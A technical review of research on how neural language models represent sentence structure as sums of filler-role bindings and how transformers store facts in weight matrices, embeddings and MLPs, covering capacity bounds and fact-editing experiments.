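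For more complicated sentences, the decoder surprisingly did better with the formula's approximations than with the model's own vectors, although it had been trained only on the latter. It reconstructed 71 percent of the sentences perfectly from the middle-layer vectors of GPT-OSS, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, and 96 percent from the approximations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a symbolic structure, which the formula reproduces without the noise. This is plausible, but the formula is also given the correct words and positions, so a word that is faint in the model's vector appears at full strength in the approximation. The higher score suggests that the decoder relies on the symbolic structure, but it doesn't show that the model's vector preserves every word.

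### Arithmetic, logic, code and language in GPT-OSS

Those experiments did not show whether a language model itself uses such structure, because the decoder was a separate network. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave GPT-OSS six tasks in four areas and let it produce the answers itself. It had to calculate expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3, draw conclusions from syllogisms and predict the output of short Python programs. The three language tasks were to rewrite sentences in the passive, in the present tense and as questions. The researchers replaced the vectors in all 25 layers, at every position from the first difference between the inputs onward.

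The best set of roles varied by task. In the code task, a letter might have the role "second element of list y". In the formula, each token's vector contained all the earlier words, and a word's role vector depended on which token's vector it appeared in. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on every task. Formulas in which each token's vector contained only that token did worse.

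This fit also bears on Marcus's objection. Depending on the task, the formula had between 185 and 3,771 roles, but its role vectors had only 50 entries. The vectors can't all be linearly independent, so they can't all have exact unbinding vectors. But any one input uses only a small fraction of the roles, so slightly overlapping role vectors may be good enough, for the same reason that sparse features can share dimensions. A model that tolerates small errors can give each place in a nested sentence its own role without multiplying the width at every level. The test sentences had relative clauses but no deep nesting, so the fit doesn't show how far the method extends.

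### Moving a word to another role

Because the formula is a sum, McCoy and colleagues can edit a single part of it. To make "polite" describe the economists instead of the tourists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtract the vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and add the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. They make this edit to GPT-OSS's own vectors at every position and layer where the formula includes the word, and the model then continues from the edited vectors.

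In the present-tense task, moving an adjective this way had the intended effect in 98 percent of cases, and moving a whole prepositional phrase did in 89 percent. In arithmetic, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and such edits succeeded 98 percent of the time. The average success rate over 31 types of edit was 90 percent. Editing only the word's own vector was nearly enough to change a filler. For role changes, accuracy dropped substantially unless the researchers also edited the other tokens' vectors, so GPT-OSS apparently spreads information about structure more widely than information about which word is present.

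Perhaps the edits merely change a word's place in the sequence, without affecting anything grammatical. To check, the researchers compared two edits that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

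If GPT-OSS encoded only word order, an edit made for one sentence should also work on the other. With prepositional phrases like these, edits worked at least 94 percent of the time on the sentences they were made for and at most 7 percent of the time on the others. The contrast was weaker with relative clauses, and in one condition edits made for the other sentence worked 61 percent of the time. So GPT-OSS encodes grammatical position, but probably mixed with word order.

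These edits are also the best answer to Fodor and McLaughlin. Although no separate group of units holds the word "polite", subtracting its contribution changes the output just as if the word had been somewhere else in the sentence. Later layers can respond to one part of a sum without being affected by the rest, as the unbinding vector [1, −1] does in the example with cats and dogs. This seems enough for the part to have effects of its own.

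### Pairs the formula has not seen

A good fit doesn't show that a network binds fillers to roles systematically. The network may have learned an unrelated vector for every pair, and the formula can fit those vectors too. The noun lists in the seven-model experiment used 300 nouns and 12 positions, with filler vectors of length 300 and role vectors of length 100. These vectors are long enough to give each noun and each position its own axis, so W can act as a table with an arbitrary vector for every pair. The fit here shows only that the model's vector is roughly a sum with one term per word.

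McCoy and colleagues confirmed the problem with an artificial network that represented each pair by a random vector. The formula fitted this network well but failed completely on pairs the researchers had left out of the fit. It succeeded on the left-out pairs in a second artificial network, which was built from tensor products.

They then ran this test on the trained networks. For example, they might fit the formula to sentences in which "doctor" is never the subject, then check whether it predicts the network's vector when "doctor" is the subject. Someone who knew everything except how to place n unfamiliar pairs could assign the n leftover words to the n empty slots at random and be right one time in n!, or one in six for three pairs. The formula clearly beat this baseline for all seven language models, except in some of their first layers, and for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic.

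The test worked for the seven models only with a penalty that encourages the formula to leave some of its dimensions unused. In the three models used to tune the penalty, it raised accuracy on unseen pairs from zero to between 86 and 90 percent. The penalty can't put structure into the language model's vectors. Many versions of the formula fit the training pairs equally well, including some that amount to a lookup table, and the penalty favours versions that reuse the same filler and role vectors. If the language model's vectors had no such regularity, these versions would still predict the unseen pairs wrongly. The arithmetic result is an exception. With two unseen pairs, accuracy during tuning reached only 43 percent, below the 50 percent expected from placing the numbers at random.

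### Deriving analogies and probes

If the formula describes a network's vectors, it should also predict what other methods find in them. Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. They fitted the formula to small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. The networks had been trained to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. When they replaced the networks' vectors with the formula's output, the networks still gave the correct answer 99.97 percent of the time, although the formula explained only 94 percent of the variance in the vectors on average (R² = 0.94). The remaining 6 percent evidently has little effect on the output.

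The fit to larger models was less uniform. The sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was above 0.90 for three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector for purposes such as search. For the period vectors of three language models, the researchers report only that it was above 0.60. They suggest that the fit was weaker there because training doesn't require a period vector to represent the whole sentence. The sentences differ only in subject, verb and object, and the formula has a separate term for each. Apart from fitting errors, the variance it leaves unexplained must therefore depend on combinations of words, such as how likely an actor is to see a chef. Such combinations may account for up to two fifths of the variance in the period vectors, and nobody has shown whether the models use this information.

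From the formula, Zhang and McCoy derive why vector analogies work. Changing the second number in a sequence from 1 to 5 changes the vector by

W((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂),

whatever the other numbers are. The vector for 2 1 7, minus that for 3 1 0, plus that for 3 5 0, should therefore equal the vector for 2 5 7. In the trained recurrent networks, the correct sequence was the closest match 99.2 percent of the time. Computing the change directly from the formula did at least as well.

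Unbinding can be used to build a linear probe that needs no training of its own. One approximately inverts W to recover the matrix of bound pairs, unbinds the role, and takes the dot product of the result with every filler vector. All three steps are linear, so together they form a linear probe. These probes were about as accurate as trained ones, and in the networks where trained probes did badly at some positions, the derived probes did badly at the same positions. It is unclear why the inversion works. In the recurrent networks, the matrix has 4,096 entries and the network's vector only 256, so many different matrices would fit the same vector. Zhang and McCoy found an approximate inverse that works, but write that they have no principled explanation for why it does.

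They also built sparse autoencoders from the formula, with one latent for each pair, and these reconstructed the models' vectors well. A list of latents can therefore hide shared structure, since "actor as subject" and "actor as object" would appear as two separate features although both contain the same vector for "actor".

None of this by itself shows that the networks share filler vectors between roles. The analogies would still hold if every filler-role pair had an unrelated vector, because the terms that stay the same cancel. The derived probes could also work in that case, because vectors of length 64 are more than enough for a table of 20 numbers in six positions. More relevant evidence comes from Zhang and McCoy's exploratory test, in which the formula generalised to unseen pairs.

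### Chosen roles and template sentences

In both studies, the researchers chose the fillers and roles themselves. McCoy and colleagues defend this choice by saying that they wanted to find out how networks encode structure, which is easier when the structure is already known, and that an earlier version of the method learned the roles automatically. They also show that more roles don't guarantee a better fit. For the letter networks trained on the three tasks that depend on order, 21 roles based on position always outperformed 729 roles based on neighbouring letters. But a formula with overly detailed roles can still fit a network that uses simpler ones. They accept that the method can show that some set of roles works without identifying the set the network uses. The method also can't distinguish tensor products from circular convolution, since W can turn the outer product into either.

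A more serious limitation is that the sentences, mostly about people in various occupations, come from templates or small artificial grammars, so every word has an unambiguous role. In ordinary text, much of the meaning depends on idioms, context and what is plausible, so a sum of separate terms may fit much less well. McCoy and colleagues agree that broader tests are needed and expect them to require methods that find the roles automatically.

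McCoy and colleagues also make no claim about how networks produce these vectors. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a feather without explaining how it grows. Transformers usually have no operation that computes an outer product of a filler and a role, so attention and the MLPs must produce similar vectors another way. The edits show that the structure affects the output, which a good fit alone could not show, but about one edit in ten fails. McCoy and colleagues take these failures as support for Smolensky's view that networks are only approximately symbolic, but the failures could equally come from badly chosen roles or an imperfect fit.

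Fodor and Pylyshyn also asked for an explanation of why systematicity is never absent. In the tests with unseen pairs, the researchers withheld the pairs only from the formula. The language model's training text probably included many sentences with doctors as subjects. When other researchers withheld combinations from a network's training, the network often handled them poorly. Kim and Linzen found in 2020 that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop systematic vectors only for combinations that appeared in its training. If so, large models are systematic mainly because their training text covers so many combinations, and nothing in their design guarantees systematicity.

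## Storing facts in weight matrices

A sum of outer products can store facts as well as bind the words of a sentence to their roles. Such a sum lasts only until the next input if it is part of a network's activations, but is available for every input if it is part of a weight matrix. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson described memories of this kind in 1972, which researchers now call linear associative memories.

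### A matrix as a memory

Each fact is a pair of vectors, a key xᵢ and a value yᵢ. To store N facts, one adds up the outer products of their values and keys:

W = Σᵢ yᵢ ⊗ xᵢ, with i running from 1 to N.

As in unbinding, one retrieves a value by multiplying the matrix by a vector, here the key itself. If all keys have length 1, the result is

Wxⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·xⱼ) = yⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)yᵢ.

The signal is yⱼ, the correct value. The rest of the sum is noise, made up of every other stored value scaled by the overlap between its key and the key being looked up.

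Suppose the keys for France, Japan and Peru are [1, 0], [0, 1] and [−0.6, −0.8], and the values for Paris, Tokyo and Lima are [1, 0], [0, 1] and [−0.8, −0.6]. The three outer products add up to a matrix with rows [1.48, 0.64] and [0.36, 1.48]. The score of a capital is the dot product of its value with the output.

| Key | Output | Paris | Tokyo | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.48, 0.36 | 1.48 | 0.36 | −1.40 |
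| Japan | 0.64, 1.48 | 0.64 | 1.48 | −1.40 |
| Peru | −1.40, −1.40 | −1.40 | −1.40 | 1.96 |

All three outputs are inaccurate. The output for France is Paris's value minus 0.6 times Lima's. No 2 × 2 matrix could return all three values exactly, because Peru's key is −0.6 times France's plus −0.8 times Japan's. Any matrix that returns the correct values for France and Japan therefore returns [−0.6, −0.8] for Peru. Still, the correct capital has the highest score in every row.

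### Accurate values and correct rankings

For a language model, usually only the ranking of the scores matters, because the model outputs the token with the highest score. A matrix can store far more pairs if it only has to get this ranking right.

With random keys and values of length 1, the squared noise is about N/d times the squared signal, the same ratio as when N vectors are added. The output therefore resembles the right value only if N is well below d. A better matrix than the plain sum can return d values exactly if the keys are linearly independent, but usually not more than d.

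But the noise is spread over all d dimensions, so only about 1/√d of its length affects any one score. The standard deviation of a score is √N/d. With 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, the noise is about three times as long as the right value, but it shifts each score by only about 0.1. The right answer scores about 1, and the highest of the 9,999 wrong answers typically scores about 0.4.

The highest of N random scores is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero. It equals the right answer's score when √N/d × √(2 ln N) = 1, or d² = 2N ln N. The factor of ln N arises because the right answer must outscore every wrong answer.

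### The threshold for ranking first

This estimate assumes the plain sum and a typical key. The true limit could be different, since one may choose the best possible matrix, but that matrix has to work for all N keys. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the limit from a decoupled version of the problem. In the original, all the keys share one list of possible answers, which makes the N requirements depend on each other. In the decoupled version, each key has its own independently drawn list. A matrix chosen without looking at the vectors then ranks the right answer first with probability 1/N for each key, and for all N keys with probability N⁻ᴺ = e^(−N ln N). Since the matrix has d² adjustable numbers, one would expect it to reach its limit when N ln N is some fixed fraction of d². With methods from statistical physics, they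 calculated this fraction:

N ln N / d² = 1/2.

For d = 1,000, N ln N must be 500,000, which gives about 46,500 pairs.

The physics calculation is not a proof, but Giorlandino and colleagues have since proved the threshold for the decoupled problem, starting from a draft by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that they checked and revised. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved it for the original problem in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. To store the facts, W must make the right answer's score minus each wrong answer's score positive, and each of these differences is a linear function of W. The paper shows that above the threshold, some positive multiples of these functions add up to zero for every W, so the functions can't all be positive and no matrix can store that many facts.

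The plain sum works only up to N ln N / d² = 1/8, a quarter of the optimal load. For d = 1,000, that is about 13,200 pairs. Beyond that, it still ranks the right answer first for most keys, but a few right answers have unusually low scores. Barnfield and colleagues reserve a small block of dimensions to correct these exceptions, which is enough to reach the optimal load. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices near the optimal load leave the wrong scores as spread out as in the plain sum, but raise every right score to just above the highest wrong one, with little variation between keys.

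The threshold is exact only as d goes to infinity, and matrices of realistic size can store more pairs than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more precise formula, d² = N(2 ln N − 3 ln ln N), which gives about 66,700 pairs for d = 1,000. They derived it from a simplified model and have not proved it, but it fits their simulations well.

A network could also use a weaker test in its middle layers, because later layers can still choose among several candidates. Barnfield and colleagues require the right answer to score higher than the average of the highest-scoring wrong answers, for example the top 1 percent. This guarantees that the right answer ranks in roughly the top 1 percent of all answers. Under this test, N can grow in proportion to d², without the logarithm. For the top 1 percent, their formula gives about 0.123d² pairs, with success for all but a vanishing fraction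 of keys. For d = 1,000, that is 123,000 pairs, but each key narrows the answer down only to about 1,230 candidates.

| Test for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, random vectors | Approximate number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Return every value exactly | 1,000 |
| Rank every right answer first, plain sum | 13,200 |
| Rank every right answer first, best matrix | 46,500 |
| Beat the average of the top 1 percent of wrong answers | 123,000 |

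The matrix doesn't need full rank to store many pairs. Giorlandino and colleagues also analyzed products of two narrower matrices. With an inner width of 250 instead of 1,000, the two factors have half as many weights as the full matrix. They can still store about 30,000 pairs with every right answer ranked first.

These results assume that every key has a different answer, which is not true of most facts: thousands of people were born in London. Nichani, Lee and Bietti note in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) that the capacity of a linear memory can fall to about d when keys share answers. In the extreme case of two possible answers, only the difference between their scores matters. This difference is the dot product of the key with a single vector of d numbers, so the d² weights can do no more than those d numbers could.

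### Hopfield networks and attention

John Hopfield used the same sum of outer products in 1982, but each pattern in his network is both key and value. The network has d units, each either +1 or −1. It starts from a damaged pattern and updates one unit at a time, setting each to the sign of its weighted input, until no unit changes. If recall succeeds, the final state is the original pattern.

A Hopfield network of d units can store about 0.14d random patterns if a small share of wrong units is acceptable. Robert McEliece and colleagues showed in 1987 that the limit drops to about d/(4 ln d) if the network must restore every pattern perfectly. With 1,000 units, these limits are about 140 and 36 patterns. The ranking memory's 46,500 pairs are about 330 times as many items as the 140 patterns, but they hold only about five times as much information. Picking one of 46,500 answers takes about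 15.5 bits, while a random pattern of 1,000 signs contains 1,000 bits.

Modern Hopfield networks store far more patterns. In 2016, Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the dot product between the current state and each pattern with a steeper function, so the closest pattern counts for much more than the others. With an exponential function, the number of retrievable patterns grows exponentially with d. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues later showed that one update of a continuous-valued version is the same operation as attention. The current state serves as the query and the stored patterns as the keys, and attention also uses an exponential function.

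Zhong and colleagues estimate how much the exponential function in attention reduces noise when the query exactly matches one of N random keys. For keys of length 128, the ratio of squared noise to squared signal falls from about N/128 in a linear memory to about N divided by 900 million in attention. For a text of 100,000 tokens, a linear memory would be useless, while attention would have almost no noise.

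But this doesn't mean that exponentially many facts fit into a fixed set of weights. A memory with an exponential function has to store each pattern as a separate vector, so it grows with each one. Attention likewise keeps a key and a value for each token of the text and discards them afterward. The information it retrieves this way comes from the text, so facts learned in training have to come from the weights.

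### MLPs as memories

Most research on stored facts has focused on the MLPs. With ReLU neurons and no biases, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σₐ ReLU(wₐ·x)uₐ,

where wₐ contains the weights into neuron a and uₐ the weights out of it. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading wₐ as a key and uₐ as a value. In a language model with 16 layers, they collected the texts that most strongly activated a sample of neurons, and human annotators found recurring patterns for all of them. The patterns were mostly about wording in the lower layers and more often about meaning in the upper ones.

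In at least two thirds of the cases Geva and colleagues examined, the token that a layer's output ranked highest was not the top token of any single neuron, which is evidence against each neuron storing one fact. Storing one fact per neuron would also use weights inefficiently, since an MLP with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons would store only 4,000 facts in its eight million weights.

Nichani and colleagues showed that an MLP can do much better. They assume that the vectors for all keys and answers are random and fixed, so that only the weights between them can store anything; what changes when a network also learns its embeddings is a separate question. In this setting, an MLP with m neurons can store a number of pairs proportional to md, apart from logarithmic factors. Their construction uses a random first layer and chooses the second so that the output is approximately

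Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)ᵖ.

This is a linear memory with each overlap raised to a power p. When p = 3, an overlap of 0.1 becomes 0.001, while the right key's overlap with itself stays at 1. This reduces the noise without increasing d, and adding neurons increases capacity.

### Combining subject and relation

A fact such as (France, capital of, Paris) has two keys, the subject and the relation. Nichani and colleagues therefore analyzed a one-layer transformer that has to output the answer when given a sequence containing a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens. They describe two ways to store the facts.

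One way to store facts uses attention alone. The weights map "France" to the sum of all answers that go with France, such as its capital and its president, and they map "capital" to the sum of all capitals. Paris is the only answer in both sums, so it scores highest. This works only if different relations have different possible answers. The other way uses attention only to find the two tokens and add their vectors, and the MLP stores an answer for each sum. The MLP needs enough weights for all the facts, and at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer.

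In both cases, the number of facts can grow almost in proportion to the number of weights that store them. Nichani and colleagues also trained transformers of various shapes on random facts. The number of facts a transformer learned with at least 99 percent accuracy was proportional to its total number of weights, and a model with fewer MLP weights could store as many facts if it had more attention weights. So one can't tell from the architecture alone which part will hold the facts.

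### Building an MLP that a transformer can use

The construction by Nichani and colleagues falls short of the best possible growth rate by logarithmic factors, and in practice it needs many more weights than trained MLPs do. It also assumes that the MLP receives exactly the right key, whereas attention usually leaves traces of other tokens in the vector. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore study the margin, the difference between the right answer's score and the highest wrong one. They placed a trained, fact-storing MLP behind a separately trained attention layer. With clean keys, the MLP always ranked the right answer first once its smallest margin was positive, but the combined model was reliable only when that margin was larger.

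They also give a formula for building such an MLP without training it:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A and G are random matrices with m rows. To obtain B, one computes Axᵢ ⊙ Gxᵢ for every stored key and adds up the outer products of the values with these vectors. On average, the dot product of two such vectors is proportional to the squared overlap of their keys, so the MLP approximates a memory with p = 2. For random keys and values, the smallest margin is at least about

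1 − C√(N ln N/(md)),

where C is a constant. The MLP can therefore store on the order of md/ln N facts, which matches the growth rate of an information-theoretic upper limit. For the same number of facts, the earlier construction needed 10 to 104 times as many weights as the best version of this one. Trained MLPs still store more facts than the constructed ones.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that one can rewrite any MLP as a memory of this general type, after correcting for correlations between its neurons' activations. This result is weaker than their title suggests. The proof requires only examples varied enough to make the correction possible, and the "stored" values are the MLP's own outputs for those examples. An MLP that computes something unrelated to facts can be rewritten in the same way, so the result can't show that a trained MLP works by storing pairs.

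### Learning the facts

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training finds them when the embeddings are random and overlap. The transformer has to find one marked token in a sequence and output its partner from a fixed list. The paper analyzes three steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

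The required number of training examples depends on the width, the number of neurons and the length of the sequences together. When the random weights in the MLP are the main source of noise, this number is proportional to

ML²/(d√m),

apart from logarithmic factors, where M is the size of the vocabulary and L the length of the sequence. Twice the length then requires four times as many examples, and twice the width requires half as many. For short sequences, the transformer can learn from close to the minimum number of examples while using close to the minimum number of weights. For long ones, it needs more of at least one. Vural and colleagues observed similar trade-offs after longer training, but their task is much simpler than learning from ordinary text, because a special vector marks the relevant token.

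Nichani and colleagues found that a simplified transformer learns facts in two stages if there are many more subjects than relations. It first learns which answers are possible for each relation and ignores the subject, so at this stage it would answer a question about the capital of France with a random capital. They regard this as a form of hallucination, which means producing plausible but false statements. Language models behave similarly with obscure entities, although the analysis covers only training on equally frequent facts.

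### Where trained models recall facts

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing to find where a language model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved all its activations. They then ran the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" much less likely. They repeated this noisy run many times, each time restoring the saved activation at one position and layer, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

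Across about a thousand facts, restoring activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in the late layers and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. The first result is unsurprising because the model is about to produce its answer there. At the end of the subject's name, the output of the middle-layer MLPs contributed much more than that of attention.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They prevented attention from reading particular positions in particular layers and checked which of these interventions harmed the answer. Their account has three steps:

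1. The early and middle MLPs add many attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject's name.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention at the last token reads the subject's vector and extracts the attribute that fits the relation.

Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, also store links between subjects and attributes in their weights. These models therefore store facts in attention layers as well as in MLPs, as the experiments of Nichani and colleagues would suggest.

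### What an edit shows about storage

Meng and colleagues used their result to change facts stored in a model. They treated the second matrix of a middle-layer MLP as a linear associative memory. The key was the MLP's typical neuron activations at the end of the subject's name, and the value was a vector that made the model produce the new answer. They added a single outer product to the matrix, scaled to affect other keys as little as possible. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when the question was worded differently.

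The edit shows that this layer can influence the answer, but not that its matrix had stored the tower's location. Adding the same outer product to a matrix that contained nothing about the Eiffel Tower could also change the answer, as long as that matrix receives a distinctive key for the tower. The new value would enter the residual stream and could outweigh what the other layers contribute. The old fact may therefore have been somewhere else or spread over many layers.

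Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this objection in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For individual facts in GPT-J, they compared the causal tracing result at each layer with the success of an edit there. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded at layers where restoring the activations had little effect. Causal tracing identifies activations that carry the information needed for the answer, but the weights that produced this information may be in earlier layers.

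Researchers can more safely infer where facts are stored from where they can be edited if they put the facts into the network themselves. Garcia and colleagues did this in a small transformer whose MLP held all the facts. To edit some of them, they replaced the whole MLP with a new one for the updated list. This changed the intended facts almost perfectly and left the others intact. When they used existing methods to edit 10 percent of the facts, scores on the same two goals were as low as about 30 percent. Replacing an MLP in a large language model would be much harder because it would require a list of everything the old MLP contributed, including whatever it does besides storing facts.

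## How many facts a transformer can hold

Researchers who invent the facts and train a network on them from scratch know exactly how much it has to store, which they measure in bits. Specifying one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A network's bits per parameter is the number of bits it has learned divided by its number of parameters, or weights, including those in the embedding table.

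### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of between 10,000 and 10 million people. Each person has a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which together take 47.6 bits to specify. The biographies state these facts using randomly chosen sentence templates, so the wording varies. Partial knowledge is also counted, so if a model assigns equal probability to ten universities, including the correct one, this counts as 4.9 of the 8.2 bits needed to specify the university.

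When the training text stated every fact 1,000 times, GPT-2-style models stored about 2 bits per parameter at best, and none stored more than 2.3. This held for models with one million to half a billion parameters, and depth and width had little effect. Ten million biographies contain about 516 million bits, including roughly 4 bits for each name, so a model needs about 290 million parameters to learn them almost perfectly. When the text stated every fact only 100 times, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

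Removing all the MLPs made almost no difference after 1,000 exposures, which is further evidence that attention weights can store facts. After 100 exposures, removing them cut capacity by more than a third. When Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the parameters of trained models to 8 bits each, the effect was negligible, but rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit parameter can hold at most 8 bits, so the networks rounded to 8 bits were using about a quarter of their available storage.

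In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contained no facts or grammar. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how many fewer bits are needed to describe the training data when the trained model is available. This amount grew with the dataset until it reached a ceiling, which averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit training and 3.8 for 32-bit training. Doubling the precision added only 9 percent. They usually summarize the result as 3.6 bits per parameter, although individual models ranged from 2.9 to 4.2. All of these figures are lower bounds, because models might store more with longer or better training.

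Results are similar for facts about the real world. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on triples, including some from the public database Wikidata, and found that the number of memorised facts grew linearly with model size. With fewer than about 35 passes through the data, the models recalled almost nothing accurately. Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all of Wikidata would take around a trillion parameters with 100 passes. This probably overestimates how many parameters are needed to store that many facts, because, as Basareh and colleagues point out, recall in the same study kept improving up to 1,000 passes.

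Studies commonly find that a transformer's capacity grows linearly with its number of parameters, but the slope depends on the data and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) also found linear growth using random labels, with a slope of only 0.78 bits per parameter.

### How narrow a network can be

Basareh and colleagues asked how a transformer's width must grow with the number of facts it learns. They gave each entity its own token and generated triples with three relations and random objects. For eleven datasets, from 45 to 49,920 facts, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact without error. An automated search tuned the training settings for each dataset, and each network trained on each fact up to 40,000 times.

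The smallest sufficient width rose from 3.3 to 19, averaged over three runs. So the number of facts increased more than a thousandfold while the width increased about sixfold. The best fit was

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09,

where N is the number of facts. For large N, doubling the number of facts adds only about two dimensions. A power law fit the full range significantly worse, but the datasets of up to 6,240 facts could not have settled the matter alone. The result also depended on the tuning. When the researchers tuned only the learning rate and the batch size, the required width grew roughly as N to the power 0.75.

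Capacity grew more slowly than depth. At a width of 8, one layer could hold 730 facts and sixteen layers could hold 4,850, or 6.6 times as many. The training budget may partly explain this, since it was the same for all depths and the deeper networks typically used most of it.

With 49,920 facts, the transformer has only 4,617 attention and MLP weights. The facts contain about 700,000 bits, so if these weights stored all of them, each would have to hold 152 bits, far more than a 32-bit number can. Most of the information must therefore be in the embeddings.

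### A sum of answers and a selector

Ravfogel and colleagues describe how embeddings could store it. Suppose that each of eight people has a teacher, a doctor and a landlord among the eight. Each person gets a code of three signs, which stands for that person as an answer. Ben's code is [1, −1, 1], Cara's is [−1, −1, 1] and Dan's is [1, 1, −1]. If Ann's teacher is Ben, her doctor is Cara and her landlord is Dan, her embedding consists of their three codes in a row, followed by a zero:

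[1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 0].

Ann's embedding is a sum of three vectors, each with one person's code in its own block of entries and zeros elsewhere. The embedding of a relation has zeros in all three blocks and a number at the end: 1 for teacher, 2 for doctor and 3 for landlord. When the question is who Ann's doctor is, attention adds the embeddings of "Ann" and "doctor", which changes the last entry of Ann's vector to 2.

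The MLP now has to keep the second block and erase the other two. For each block ℓ, it computes a penalty c = 2|j − ℓ|, where j is the number of the relation, and replaces every entry v in the block with

ReLU(v − c) − ReLU(−v − c).

In the second block, c is 0 and the formula returns v. In the first and third blocks, c is 2 and v is either 1 or −1, so both ReLUs receive negative numbers and the formula returns 0. Adding up the three blocks gives [−1, −1, 1]. Its dot product is 3 with Cara's code, 1 with Ben's and −3 with Dan's, so the network outputs "Cara".

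The same MLP weights work for all eight people and would still work if everybody changed doctors, as long as the embeddings changed too. For N people, each code needs at least log₂ N signs. Ravfogel and colleagues use six times as many to keep the codes well apart, so R relations require a width of 6R log₂ N + 1, and the MLP needs on the order of R log N neurons. For a million people and three relations, the width is about 360.

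To see whether training finds such a solution, they trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations, each matching subjects to answers at random. When the input embeddings were trained, a width of 128 was always enough to learn every fact. When the embeddings were fixed at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, 16 relations required a width of 512. In another experiment with eight relations and 64 neurons, the width needed for 95 percent accuracy grew with log N when the embeddings were trained and roughly in proportion to N when they were fixed.

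As predicted, a separate linear map for each relation could recover the answers from the learned embeddings of held-out subjects almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues used these maps to calculate the smallest change to a subject's vector that should swap one answer for another. After this change, the network gave the new answer for that relation and largely kept its answers for the others.

In their best test, they replaced all the facts at once by drawing new random answers for every subject. They used the linear maps to calculate embeddings that should encode these answers, and left the MLP unchanged. Without further training, the network answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly. An MLP that stored particular pairs of subjects and answers could not have done this. In the control network, which had learned with fixed random embeddings, accuracy on the new facts was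 near chance.

The mistakes of networks that are too narrow also fit the account. With 16 relations and a width of 48, a network got 59 percent of the facts right. Of its errors, 84 percent were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, such as naming Ann's landlord when asked for her doctor. If the errors were random, 0.4 percent would be of this kind. In a network with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy, 39 percent of errors were.

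The evidence for language is more preliminary. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 English sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. After the model had memorised nearly all of them, linear probes on its embeddings ranked the right token first in 71 percent of held-out cases. In a similar experiment where every entity had a single token, the figure was over 97 percent. They also probed large pretrained models, where the probes worked best somewhat past the middle of the network. They ran no other tests on those models, so it remains open whether a selector reads the sum in them.

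### Counting every parameter

Logarithmic width is consistent with the linear growth that the earlier studies found, once the embedding table is counted. Each of the N subjects needs its own row with on the order of R log N entries, so the table has on the order of NR log N parameters. There are NR facts to store, and choosing each answer from N candidates takes log₂ N bits, so random facts contain about NR log₂ N bits. The table therefore grows at the same rate as the information in it. Ravfogel and colleagues write that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a network whose MLP stores the facts. The advantage of the table is computational, since the network only has to read one row for each token.

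Garcia and colleagues prove that no design can improve on this growth rate if each parameter has a fixed number of bits. The number of parameters needed to store arbitrary facts is then at least of the order of the number of keys times the logarithm of the number of possible values. Fewer parameters can be enough only if their precision increases with the size of the dataset. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to memorise N examples. Since N random yes-or-no labels contain N bits, each of those parameters would have to hold about √N bits.

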